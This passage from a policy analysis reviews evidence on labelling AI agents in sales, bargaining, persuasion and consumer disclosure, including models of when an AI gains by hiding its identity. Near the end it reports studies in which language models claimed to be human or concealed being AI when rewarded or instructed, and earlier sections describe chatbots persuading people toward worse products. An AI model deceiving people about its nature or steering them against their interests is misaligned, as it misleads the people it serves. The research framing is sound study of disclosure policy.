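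A disclosure duty is therefore more certain to cause an early loss than a later gain. In Jiang and colleagues' game, a trustor saw after every round exactly what the trustee she rejected would have returned. A customer who refuses to deal with a labelled sales bot does not find out what it would have offered her, and if she is buying a car or a house, she may not buy another for years. She could learn faster if the label named the company or the particular system, because she could then tell its record apart from those of other bots. The label in these experiments identified the counterpart only as a bot, which was enough because all the bots behaved alike.

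## Disclosure in sales, customer service and persuasion

People who play a bargaining game have agreed to take part and earn money by playing, whereas someone who picks up a sales call has agreed to nothing and can hang up. Labeling the caller as an AI may therefore hurt a seller more than the same label hurts a player in the laboratory. Commercial studies also measure several outcomes. A label can change how much people trust whoever is using the AI, whether they buy, and whether a message changes their opinion, but it may affect one of these without affecting the others.

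### Sales calls with and without a label

In *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), a Chinese financial company randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to six groups, and each customer received a tightly scripted call offering to renew a loan. Proficient workers called one group and inexperienced workers called another. A chatbot called the other four groups. It disclosed that it was a chatbot at the start of the call, at the end of the conversation but before the customer decided, after the customer decided, or not at all.

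The undisclosed bot sold as much as the proficient workers and four times as much as the inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call cut the purchase rate by about 80%. This is a relative fall, so if the undisclosed bot sold 100 loans, the disclosed bot would sell about 20 from the same number of calls, and the inexperienced workers about 25.

Customers hanging up did not explain the result. Those who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, ended the conversation sooner, and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The loss was smaller among customers who had used AI before and when the disclosure came late. But late disclosure does little to protect customers, because they have already heard the whole pitch without knowing it came from a machine.

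An 80% loss is far larger than anything in the bargaining games, where players labelled AI earned 18% less than players labelled human. Part of the reason may be that a purchase is all or nothing, so even slight reluctance can lead a customer to refuse, whereas a player in a bargaining game can offer the AI slightly less. The customer may also judge the offer by the label. Bots can make calls very cheaply, so a call from a bot is more likely to be part of a mass campaign than an offer chosen for her.

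A later trial found a much smaller effect. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) studied a voice chatbot that called 11,000 drivers for YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. Disclosing at the start of the call that it was a chatbot made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. Both trials compared a labelled bot with an unlabelled one, which is the relevant comparison for a disclosure duty. But responding to a call is a much smaller commitment than renewing a loan, and drivers who need work have a good reason to listen to whoever is offering it.

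Xu and colleagues also tried making the bot sound more human by adding interjections and filler words such as "um". This raised the chance of a response by 5.6%, the length of conversations by 24.9% and drivers' intention to accept an order by 10.1%. The gains were similar with and without disclosure, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, and YunYou adopted the new style.

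A firm can label its bot truthfully and then use a human-sounding voice to win back some of the trust that the label removed. This is a cheap way to obey a disclosure law without losing business, but it may concern regulators because drivers also gave more information to the bot that sounded human.

Both trials used older technology. Luo and colleagues published their study three years before ChatGPT was released, and Xu's business school had described the freight results by September 2023.

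### AI agents that people know to be AI

Three larger studies compare human workers with AI agents that identified themselves or were easy to recognise. None had a group that dealt with an AI without knowing it, so they can't isolate the effect of disclosure. They do show how well an AI can perform when people know it is an AI, and the results range from poor to better than human.

AI callers have done worse than people at debt collection. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese consumer lender whose AI callers had an obviously synthetic voice. The lender randomly assigned some overdue debts to human callers and others to AI callers, with people taking over the AI's cases on the sixth day. By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount. After people took over, the gap fell to 2 points by day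 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but it barely shrank over the following 11 months. Borrowers first called by an AI were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments.

Part of the problem was that, on the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise an AI that they would pay, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. This resembles the trust games, in which people felt less need to repay an AI that had trusted them. But the AI was also a limited caller, which sorted borrowers' answers into seven categories and ended the call when an answer fitted none of them. Human callers also made nearly one more call per borrower per day, although this can't explain the difference on the first answered call. The study therefore doesn't separate people's reaction to an AI from their reaction to a rather bad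 caller.

Job applicants were much more welcoming of AI interviewers. In *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a recruitment company randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The AI said at the start that it was an AI. Applicants knew that human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

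| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Survey respondents who reported gender discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay in it for at least a month. They accepted offers about as often as the others and were about as willing to recommend the company, although they found the conversation less natural. When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. (After the experiment, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company.)

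The main sign of resistance is that 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. That is a real harm to people who needed a job, but it is far smaller than an 80% loss. Much of the difference between the studies may come from what the AI was asking for. The interviewer gave applicants a chance to present themselves to a human who would judge them later, while the debt collector asked debtors for money.

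*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports an online shopping trial in which a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant did about as well as human staff. The trial covered 100 websites, 20 of which also had people answering customers by chat. Among visitors to those 20 sites who sent a message, 11.26% of those who reached the AI and 11.20% of those who reached a person went on to buy, make a booking or become a promising sales lead. The 95% confidence interval for the relative difference runs from −5% to +6%. Customers rated the two almost equally, at 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5, and a conversation cost 6 cents with the AI and $3.40 with a person.

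The source warrants caution because Tannenbaum runs the company that sells the chatbot, and nobody independent reviewed the statistics. The paper also gives the largest acceptable shortfall against human staff as 10% in one place and 7% in another, though the result is within both limits. Visitors who disliked the idea of talking to an AI may never have sent a message, which would leave them out of the comparison.

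Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with an 80% loss from labelling. If the label had cut this chatbot's sales by 80%, an unlabelled version would have sold to about 55% of the people who wrote to it, five times the rate of human staff. The label may have reduced sales, but not plausibly by close to that much. These customers had started the conversation themselves, whereas the customers in the 2019 experiment were answering an unexpected call.

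Haggling would be the closest commercial match to the bargaining games. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Deng, 2026), a field experiment registered in February 2026, varies how much generative AI supports decisions in negotiations between real buyers and sellers on Xianyu, the Chinese second-hand marketplace.

### Trust in people who admit to using AI

A professor who says she graded an essay with AI is disclosing how she did her work, which differs from a chatbot disclosing that it is an AI, because the student still has a human counterpart. Her disclosure can still reduce trust. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people trust someone less after learning that they used AI. Trust fell by 16% among students judging a professor, 18% among investors judging a firm that used AI in its advertisements, and 20% among clients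 judging a graphic designer, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to people seeing the use of AI as less legitimate, meaning that it falls short of what they expect from someone in that role. Wording the disclosure differently didn't prevent the loss, and neither did making it mandatory. The second result matters for policy because it suggests that people still hold a disclosure against someone when a rule requires it from everybody. They apparently react more to the use of AI than to the decision to mention it.

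The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* explains that people lose trust in someone who discloses using AI, but lose even more if the use comes out later. Users therefore do best if they hide it and are never caught. This supports a disclosure duty with some enforcement, since otherwise honest users lose trust that dishonest ones often keep.

A loss of trust doesn't necessarily change behaviour. In the trust game by Purcell and colleagues, people sent about as much money when they knew an AI had helped with their partner's message. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads*, which combines a field experiment on social media with a survey experiment, found that consumers responded better to advertisements when they learned ChatGPT had been involved. This doesn't contradict the 18% fall, because an investor judging a firm has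 more to lose than a consumer looking at an advertisement.

Disclosing the use of AI doesn't always lower trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of how much detail news readers receive about the use of AI, found that only some disclosures did. Readers who want more transparency can still trust an article less when they get it, so a publisher may have to choose how much to tell them.

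### Labels on persuasive messages

Labels seem to affect opinions least. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The labels did not significantly change this effect, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

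This study provides good evidence on labelling rules because it includes an unlabelled group, and 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it. However, a reader can judge a written argument without trusting its author, while a customer often has to take a seller's word. The label "expert AI model" was also flattering, and a plain statement that an AI wrote the message might have worked differently. People can resist or ignore a short text more easily than a conversation.

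A chatbot can strongly influence people even when they know whose interests it serves. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest in the choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive to promote a fund were significantly less effective.

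In experiments by von Schenk and colleagues, telling people who would benefit made them more generous to a machine. In the fund experiment, disclosing the adviser's interest did not make people more careful, even though they had only two products to choose from and one was plainly worse. A label can give people a reason to be suspicious, but they still have to work out what is wrong with the advice.

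### What a lost sale means

A customer who refuses to buy from a labelled bot may be turning down a useful service because she dislikes machines, in which case the label harms her. But if she is turning down something she doesn't need and that a hidden bot would have talked her into, the label protects her. The seller loses the same amount in both cases.

Luo and colleagues favour the first reading. They attribute the lost sales to a subjective perception of machines, which persisted even though the bot was objectively competent. Choi and colleagues, describing the same experiment, call the loan offer attractive. Sales also fell less among customers with experience of AI, which suggests that some of the others were misjudging the bot.

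But the hidden bot's sales don't show whether customers benefited. It sold as well as proficient workers and made four times as many sales as inexperienced ones. The inexperienced workers may have failed to explain a good loan, or the bot may have persuaded people to borrow who would have been better off without the money. The fund experiment shows that a chatbot can talk people into a bad product.

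Some customers may have had good reasons to refuse that were unrelated to the loan. Erie Meyer, then chief technologist of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said in Marketplace's *For banking customers, AI chatbots may have trust issues* (2023) that a huge number of people had complained to the agency about getting stuck in circular conversations with bank chatbots. It's unfair to call a customer with that experience prejudiced, even though she may be wrong about the next bot.

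What customers do after the purchase could settle the matter. Suppose two equal groups receive the same calls, and the hidden bot makes H sales while the labelled one makes L. Suppose also that everyone who buys from the labelled bot would have bought from the hidden one. If h and l are the shares of these two sets of buyers who later cancel, the cancellation rate among the customers whom the label put off is

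r = (H · h − L · l) / (H − L)

If the hidden bot makes 100 sales and 9 are cancelled, while the labelled one makes 20 and 1 is cancelled, the implied cancellation rate among the 80 sales the label prevented is r = (9 − 1)/80 = 10%. The researcher can compare r with the cancellation rate among customers of proficient human workers. If the two are similar, the label mostly prevented ordinary sales. If r is much higher, it mostly prevented sales that customers would have regretted.

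Cancellations are an imperfect sign of regret, since some people may cancel out of anger at having been deceived. The 2019 experiment could help separate the two, because the customers who learned about the bot only after deciding bought under the same conditions as those who never learned. Any extra cancellations among the customers who learned later would be due to the discovery itself. For loans, missed repayments would be more informative than cancellations, because people often keep a loan they shouldn't have taken.

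A trial would need both a hidden bot and a record of what happened afterwards, and none of these trials reports both.

| Trial | Same AI with and without a label | Outcomes reported |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, loan sales | Yes | Purchase decision, length of call |
| Xu and colleagues, freight orders | Yes | Response, length of call, intention to accept |
| Choi and colleagues, debt collection | No | Repayments over a year |
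| Jabarian and Henkel, job interviews | No | Job offers, starts and retention |
| Tannenbaum, online shopping | No | Purchases, returns, cancellations, complaints |

Tannenbaum's trial comes closest to measuring regret. Compared with visitors who had no chat agent, those offered the labelled AI returned 4.0% of orders instead of 4.1%, cancelled 11.9% of bookings instead of 12.2%, and made 0.18 complaints per 1,000 visitors instead of 0.20. Revenue per visitor was also 10% higher, so the chatbot seems to have increased sales without a large increase in regret.

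The averages mostly reflect customers who would have bought anyway, so they offer limited reassurance about the people the chatbot persuaded. The trial tested only whether the chatbot raised the return rate by more than half a percentage point. The chatbot increased the number of sales by roughly 8%, so by the formula above, a half-point rise would mean that customers returned about 11% of the extra orders, nearly three times the normal rate. The trial's best estimate is that the return rate did not rise at all, but a test that lenient could miss a good deal of regret among the people the chatbot persuaded.

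A new trial with a hidden bot would now be unlawful for many firms in the European Union and some American states. The quickest answer may come from the company in the 2019 experiment, which presumably still has records of which customers renewed their loans after talking to a bot that never identified itself, and whether they repaid them.

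## A model of when an AI gains by hiding what it is

In the 2019 sales trial, a bot that hid its identity sold about five times as many loans as one that said it was a bot, so the lender had an obvious reason not to disclose. The incentive is less obvious in bargaining, where an AI that identifies itself may receive lower offers but may also learn more about what the other side will accept. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) models when the loss outweighs the gain.

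Their paper is theoretical, and they ran no experiment with people. They assumed a value for how much people change their behaviour towards a known AI, so the model shows what follows if people react in a given way, but not how people actually react.

### How the model works

Humans and AIs play the ultimatum game over a pie worth 1. Each human offers p as proposer and accepts any offer of at least q as responder. When she knows her partner is an AI, her offer changes by the proportion c_p and her minimum by the proportion c_q. For example, if she offers people 0.40 and c_p is −0.10, she offers 0.36 to a partner she knows is an AI.

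An agent in the responder's role accepts an offer of p with probability

f(p) = 1 / (1 + exp[θ(p_c − p)])

The responder accepts half of the offers equal to p_c, and θ sets how sharply the acceptance rate rises around p_c. With p_c = 0.25 and θ = 10, the responder accepts 18% of offers of 0.10 and 82% of offers of 0.40.

An agent in the proposer's role estimates the lowest offer the human will accept and offers exactly that. Its accuracy, α, is the probability that the estimate is high enough for the human to accept. Cimpeanu and Stewart treat the cost of estimating too high as negligible.

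Honesty, β, is the probability that the human knows the agent is artificial. It is 0 for an agent that always hides and 1 for an agent that always discloses. Disclosure may also improve the agent's estimates, perhaps because people tell an honest agent more about what they want. The accuracy gain, ε, is the share of too-low estimates that disclosure prevents. If ε = 0.1, for example, disclosure reduces a 50% rate of too-low estimates to 45%.

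### What hidden agents do to a population

Cimpeanu and Stewart first examined a population in which many humans and a minority of agents play each other repeatedly. Humans tend to copy others who earn more, and they occasionally try something slightly different. Without agents, the humans end up offering nothing and accepting anything. The agents counter this by rejecting low offers and paying people whatever they demand. Nobody knows the agents are there, so β is 0 throughout.

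One possible outcome is that fairness spreads. Everyone's offer and minimum settle at the same level, r, where

(1 − r) · f′(r) = f(r) + (1 − γ)/γ

Here γ is the share of a person's interactions that are with agents, and f′ is the slope of the agents' acceptance rule. The left side is what a person gains by offering slightly more, because agents accept more often. The right side is what she loses by giving more to agents who would have accepted anyway and to humans who would have taken less. If agents account for a tenth of interactions, the last term is 9, and the equation has a solution only if acceptance rises very steeply. With p_c = 0.25, θ must be above about 50. At that value, an agent accepts 10% of offers of 0.21 and 90% of offers of 0.29. A "fair" offer in this outcome is roughly whatever the agents enforce, here about a quarter of the pie.

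The population can also stay selfish. Offers and minimums remain at zero unless

γ > 1 / (f′(0) − f(0) + 1)

With θ = 10, agents must make up more than 62% of interactions to guarantee an escape. With θ = 50, they must make up nearly all of them. A steep agent rejects a tiny offer as surely as an offer of nothing, so a selfish person gains nothing by being slightly less selfish. Steepness therefore makes it harder for agents to start fairness, even though it lets a few of them sustain it.

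In the remaining outcome, people demand as much as agents will give, and they offer enough to satisfy agents but less than other humans demand. With θ = 10, they offer about 0.41 and demand 0.50, so every deal between two humans fails. Cimpeanu and Stewart describe these people as fair to artificial agents and selfish to other humans. That's a little misleading, because nobody in this version can tell agents from humans, so each person makes the same offer to everyone and only the agents accept it.

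Which outcome occurs depends on how people behave at the start. In simulations with 100 humans, each outcome attracted a substantial share of the starting points. Setting p_c at 0.5 removed the outcome in which humans reject each other, leaving only complete selfishness and equal splits. (The paper numbers its cases inconsistently. Case I is the fair outcome in the results and the selfish one in the methods section, so it is safer to go by the descriptions.)

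Cimpeanu and Stewart describe simulations in which people's reactions to a known AI could evolve too, but they report population outcomes only for hidden agents. Full disclosure might well change those outcomes. Hidden agents can make people fairer to each other because a person who can't tell agents from humans has to make everyone the same offer. If agents were labeled, that person could make good offers to strict agents and poor ones to humans.

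Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma*, come closer to modelling disclosure, because people in their model can sometimes recognise AIs. They found that recognition helps cooperation when people ignore the AIs' earnings. An AI that always cooperates earns less than someone who exploits it, so a person who looks at its earnings has little reason to copy it.

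An earlier version of the model, in *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023), gives an idea of the size of this effect. If cooperating costs 1 and people respond moderately to differences in earnings, its equations imply that full cooperation is stable once AIs make up 63% of the population. If people ignore the AIs' earnings, 48% is enough. But a label that stopped people from copying AIs would have the opposite effect. Which of these a label would do is again an assumption.

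### When disclosure pays the agent

For a single human and a single agent, the agent's expected payoff over two games, one in each role, is

(1 − β) · [p · f(p) + α(1 − q)] + β · [p′ · f(p′) + α′(1 − q′)]

where p′ = p(1 + c_p) and q′ = q(1 + c_q) are the human's offer and minimum towards a known AI, and α′ = α + ε(1 − α) is the agent's accuracy after disclosure. The first bracket is the payoff from hiding and the second is the payoff from disclosing. Because β only sets the weight on each, the agent does best by always disclosing or never disclosing, whichever bracket is larger. It never gains by being honest some of the time.

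Whether an AI gains by disclosing what it is then depends on how people react, and Dvorak and colleagues measured reactions that can be used here in their games with ChatGPT. Their ultimatum pie was 10 units, so dividing the averages by 10 gives shares of a pie worth 1. The illustrative calculation below combines the two papers and is not a result from either.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
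| Offer to a human, p | 0.481 | Measured |
| Change in the offer to a known AI, c_p | −0.058 (to 0.453) | Measured |
| Minimum from a human, q | 0.412 | Measured |
| Change in the minimum from a known AI, c_q | +0.012 (to 0.417) | Measured |
| Agent's acceptance rule | p_c = 0.25, θ = 10 | Assumed by Cimpeanu and Stewart |
| Accuracy gain, ε | 0.1 | Assumed by Cimpeanu and Stewart |

As responder, the agent loses by disclosing, because people offer it less and it rejects slightly more of what they offer:

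0.453 × 0.884 − 0.481 × 0.910 = −0.037

As proposer, it has to offer slightly more, but it guesses too low less often:

(α + 0.1(1 − α)) × 0.583 − α × 0.588 = 0.058 − 0.063α

The total change is about 0.021 − 0.063α, so the agent gains from disclosure only if α is below about one third. If ε is zero, nothing offsets the lower offers, and the agent never gains from disclosure.

The more accurately an agent guesses, the fewer errors disclosure can correct. At α = 0.9, disclosure would have to prevent 71% of the remaining errors for the agent to gain from it, and above α = 0.93 the agent would not gain even if disclosure prevented all of them. Cimpeanu and Stewart note that the incentive to be honest can shift as agents become more capable; with these numbers, it shifts towards hiding.

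Even the range below one third is of little practical use to an honest agent. As proposer, an agent that guesses correctly only a third of the time keeps about 20% of the pie on average. If it offered an equal split instead, people would almost always accept and it would keep 50%. Estimating people's minimums earns more than an equal split only when α is above 0.85, and at that point disclosure benefits the agent only if it prevents almost half of the remaining errors.

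The human does better when the agent discloses, whatever its accuracy. The human's payoff formula and the same numbers give these changes, in shares of a pie over the two games:

| Agent's accuracy, α | Change in the agent's payoff | Change in the human's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.015 | +0.049 |
| 0.5 | −0.011 | +0.035 |
| 0.9 | −0.036 | +0.020 |

She gains because she gives the AI less, demands slightly more and gets an acceptable offer more often. At α = 0.5, her gain exceeds the agent's loss, so a rule forcing the agent to disclose would raise their combined payoff. At α = 0.9, the same rule would still help her but lower their combined payoff.

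All of these numbers are uncertain. The side-by-side answers in the ChatGPT games may have exaggerated the shifts. Halving c_p would raise the threshold from about one third to 0.63. If the agent accepted every offer, as a machine not designed to punish people might, the threshold would be 0.48. The accuracy gain isn't based on any measurement, and it could be negative if people tell a known AI less about what they want.

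Cimpeanu and Stewart's own formula for the threshold gives 0.39 with the same inputs, because it reverses the sign of c_q at one step. The error also seems to affect their broader claim that an AI always earns more by being honest when c_p and c_q are both positive, which they call an unambiguously positive reaction to a known AI. In their payoff formula, however, a positive c_q means that people demand more from the agent, which reduces its earnings. Honesty is certain to earn the agent more only if people offer a known AI more and demand less from it, and if disclosure does not make its estimates worse. People in the ChatGPT games offered a known AI less and demanded more from it.

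The incentive to hide is still small in this example. At α = 0.9, disclosure lowers the agent's payoff by about 4%. That is far less than the lender lost, partly because a human in this game can't refuse to deal with the agent.

### Repeated favours

The ultimatum game lets people reject a single bad deal, but many relationships consist of small favours that people only occasionally add up. Cimpeanu and Stewart model these relationships as an endlessly repeated donation game. The human keeps playing only if her share of the total payoff is at least q, while the agent aims to get at least half. Cimpeanu and Stewart assume that the agent knows q exactly.

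The agent's strategy consists of four probabilities of helping, one for each combination of what the two players did in the previous round. Cimpeanu and Stewart calculated the probability that a strategy picked at random would meet the human's minimum, and they call this probability findability. When a favour gives the recipient 1.5 times what the helper gives up, and the human wants at least 40% of the total, only about 0.01% of strategies qualify.

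Disclosure usually makes suitable strategies even rarer, unless knowing about the AI makes people accept a smaller share or makes cooperation more valuable. In the ChatGPT games, the smallest share people would accept rose slightly. This suggests that disclosure makes these strategies rarer, though minimums from one-shot games may not carry over to a long relationship.

This is a weaker reason to hide than it appears. A developer doesn't pick strategies at random, and a computer that can test millions of them can readily find ones as rare as one in 10,000. The methods section also gives a formula for constructing strategies that fix a chosen relationship between the two players' payoffs. Rarity would matter more for an agent that had to learn by trial and error with real people, who might leave before it found an acceptable strategy.

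### Strict responders and generous proposers

People in the ultimatum model take both roles, but an employer or a large retailer nearly always makes the offers. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts proposers and responders in separate populations, each with 100 humans and some number of AIs. Proposers offer either 0.5 or 0.1, and responders either insist on 0.5 or accept 0.1. Humans copy successful players in their own role, including AIs, but the AIs never change their strategies.

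Fairness spreads much more when AI responders always insist on half than when AI proposers always offer half. Generous proposers give human responders no reason to insist on a fair share, because those who would have accepted 0.1 also receive 0.5. Strict responders, however, make low offers riskier for every human proposer. When people almost always copied whoever earned more, generous AI proposers had no effect on their own, while about 58 strict AI responders were enough to make both populations fair.

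Song and colleagues also tried selective AI proposers, which offer 0.5 only to responders who would refuse less. These reward people for insisting on a fair share, much as the agents in the earlier model do by paying what people demand. About eight were enough, but they depend on predicting what each person will accept, and Song and colleagues assume these predictions are perfect. Their success also varied more with the size of the offers.

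The paper's exact counts look too low. If 58 strict AIs join 100 human responders who would accept anything, a low offer succeeds with 100 of the 158. It earns a proposer 0.9 × 100/158 = 0.57 on average, more than the 0.50 from a fair offer. By the paper's own payoff formulas, a fair offer earns a proposer more only with more than 80 strict responders, and insisting on half earns a responder more only with more than 25 selective proposers. Strict responders are still more effective than generous proposers, because no number of generous AI proposers would make insisting on half earn a human responder more than accepting anything.

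Song and colleagues did not model disclosure, but their mechanism suggests that labeling AIs could hurt human responders. Strict AI responders protect human responders only while proposers can't tell them apart. If every AI were labeled, a proposer could offer 0.5 to the AIs and 0.1 to the humans. Here people make fair offers only to avoid rejection, whereas in the invented example of averaging at the start, labels helped human partners because people wanted to be kinder to humans.

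### Whether silence gives an AI away

Economists have a well-known argument that sellers will disclose information even if no law requires it. Rational buyers assume the worst about a seller who says nothing, so sellers with anything better to show will show it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) attributes this argument to Grossman and Milgrom. If it held in bargaining, people would prove that they were human, everybody would take silence to mean an AI, and an AI would gain nothing by hiding. Neither ultimatum model includes this inference. In Cimpeanu and Stewart's model, humans react when they know that a partner is artificial but infer nothing from a missing label. In Song and colleagues' model, humans never distinguish AIs from people.

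People may not make the inference in practice either. According to *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), many sellers with something to hide stay silent, and their silence often fails to expose them. Players in the ChatGPT games treated an unknown partner like a human, but those partners couldn't identify themselves, so their silence revealed nothing about what they were.

The argument also requires proof of being human that an AI can't imitate, and an AI can easily write that it is human. Wynne's *Is This a Bot?* tested eight leading language models. Seven claimed to be human by default when the task rewarded it, and all eight hid what they were when the operator told them to. *RealityTest* found that models admitted to being AI in 75% to 91% of interactions when asked without any other context, but in only 3% to 27% when directly instructed not to reveal it. Claude Opus 4.6 went from nearly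 90% to under 5% after a single sentence of instruction. Whoever deploys an AI therefore largely decides whether it is honest about what it is, and usually keeps the gains from hiding it.

A disclosure duty changes that choice by adding a penalty for hiding, which Cimpeanu and Stewart's model doesn't include. If a firm cares only about money, gains G by hiding and is caught with probability d, it will comply when the penalty exceeds G/d. In the example with α = 0.9, G is 0.036 of a pie. If the authorities catch one case in 20, the penalty must exceed 0.72 of a pie for each pair of games.

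Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model a disclosure rule for platforms that host AI-made content. Creators choose whether to label their work, the platform detects unlabelled AI content imperfectly, and creators who are caught pay a penalty and lose viewers' trust. Requiring labels is best for the platform only when AI content is moderately valuable and moderately cheaper to make than human content. As AI improves, the platform's best policy shifts from strict deterrence to partial screening and finally to deregulation. The rule leaves creators as a group worse off even when the platform gains.

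This doesn't mean governments should drop disclosure duties as AI improves. The policy Wu and colleagues call optimal is the one that suits the platform, and a viewer deciding whether to watch a video isn't dividing money with its maker. In the worked example above, the person bargaining gains from disclosure exactly when an accurate agent would do better by hiding that it is an AI.

A disclosure duty could also change how people react to labels, which the worked example holds fixed. Cimpeanu and Stewart expect attitudes to shift with experience and with political and economic conditions. Trustors who could choose labelled bots became more accepting of them after a few rounds. If several years of compulsory labels had the same effect in bargaining, c_p could rise to zero or above, and an agent that now gains by hiding might gain by disclosing. If people instead became more hostile to labelled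 AIs, a firm would have a stronger reason to break the rule.

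## What earlier consumer disclosure rules achieved

Many laws already require disclosure. Lenders must state their interest rates, doctors must explain the risks of an operation, and restaurants in some cities must display a hygiene grade. Decades of research on such rules give some idea of what an AI label can achieve once the law requires it everywhere.

### The case against mandated disclosure

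The best-known attack on these laws is *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, by law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010). They found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone, then reviewed the research on whether such rules work. They argue that a disclosure helps only if lawmakers choose the right information, businesses present it clearly, and people read it, understand it and use it.

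Online contracts fail because hardly anyone reads them. In one study that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, about one person in 1,000 looked at the terms before agreeing, and those who did spent a median of 29 seconds on texts that averaged over 2,000 words. One software company put an offer in its licence agreement to pay $1,000 to a user who responded. The first response came after four months and 3,000 downloads.

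Other disclosures reach people but confuse them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a finding that 90% of American consumers misunderstood how a loan's quoted interest rate relates to its annual percentage rate, which lenders must disclose so that borrowers can compare loans. In one study, researchers wrote to patients about how their health plans paid doctors, then phoned to repeat the information and quiz them. Most patients still couldn't answer more than half of the questions.

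Ben-Shahar (2014) summarised the pair's later book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, by writing that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that this ignores many situations where disclosure does seem to work. One example is a randomised trial among older Americans choosing a Medicare drug plan. Some received a letter comparing what the plans would cost them personally, and 28% of them switched plans, against 17% of the comparison group. The letter cut predicted costs by about $100 a year.

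The trial comes from *Disclosure*, a more favourable review by Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014). All three support disclosure rules but accept that many have little effect on the people they are meant to inform. When American credit card companies had to show customers how much interest they would save by paying off their balance within three years, the customers who changed their behaviour saved only about $24 a year each.

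People can read and understand "You are talking to an AI" in a couple of seconds, so an AI label avoids the failures that Ben-Shahar and Schneider document best. But the label helps only if people can use the information.

### How disclosure changes the discloser

Disclosure can also work without customers paying much attention. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman found only weak evidence that energy labels influence people who buy appliances, but much stronger evidence that they influence manufacturers. So many appliances in the European Union were rated A that regulators had to add A+ and A++. In American cities that required calorie counts, fast-food chains added healthier main dishes, although most studies found the counts had little or no effect on what customers ordered.

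The reviewers call this the telltale heart effect, after Edgar Allan Poe's story of a murderer who confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart. Businesses may feel guilty about what they have to disclose, or overestimate how many customers will notice. If they overestimate, the effect may fade as they learn how many customers do notice.

Disclosure can also make the discloser behave worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice. In the experiment, which Cain's dissertation describes in detail, 147 students estimated the value of six jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average. Estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate estimates. Advisers could examine the jars closely and sent the estimators a suggested value. Some advisers earned more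 when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was too high. A note under the suggested value told some estimators about this conflict of interest.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Mean estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Mean size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
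| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised advisers' average suggestion by $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict of interest moved further from the advice, but not far enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount the advice, and because misleading someone feels more acceptable after a warning.

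The evidence on advisers' behaviour is stronger than the evidence on estimators' earnings. The drop in earnings just misses statistical significance (p = 0.052), and because people tended to undervalue the jars, inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. Disclosure does not always make advisers more biased, however. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that it reduced bias where advisers thought the norm was to put clients first and increased it where they thought the norm was self-interest. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that experiments favourable to disclosure often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

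Disclosing a conflict of interest can make people more likely to follow bad advice. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between two dice lotteries, one clearly better than the other. Some advisers gained only if people picked the worse one. When these advisers recommended the worse lottery, 52% of people complied if they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% complied if the adviser disclosed it. People trusted the advice less after the disclosure but felt awkward refusing it, because that would now imply that the adviser was corrupt. They complied much less often when they learned of the conflict privately from someone else.

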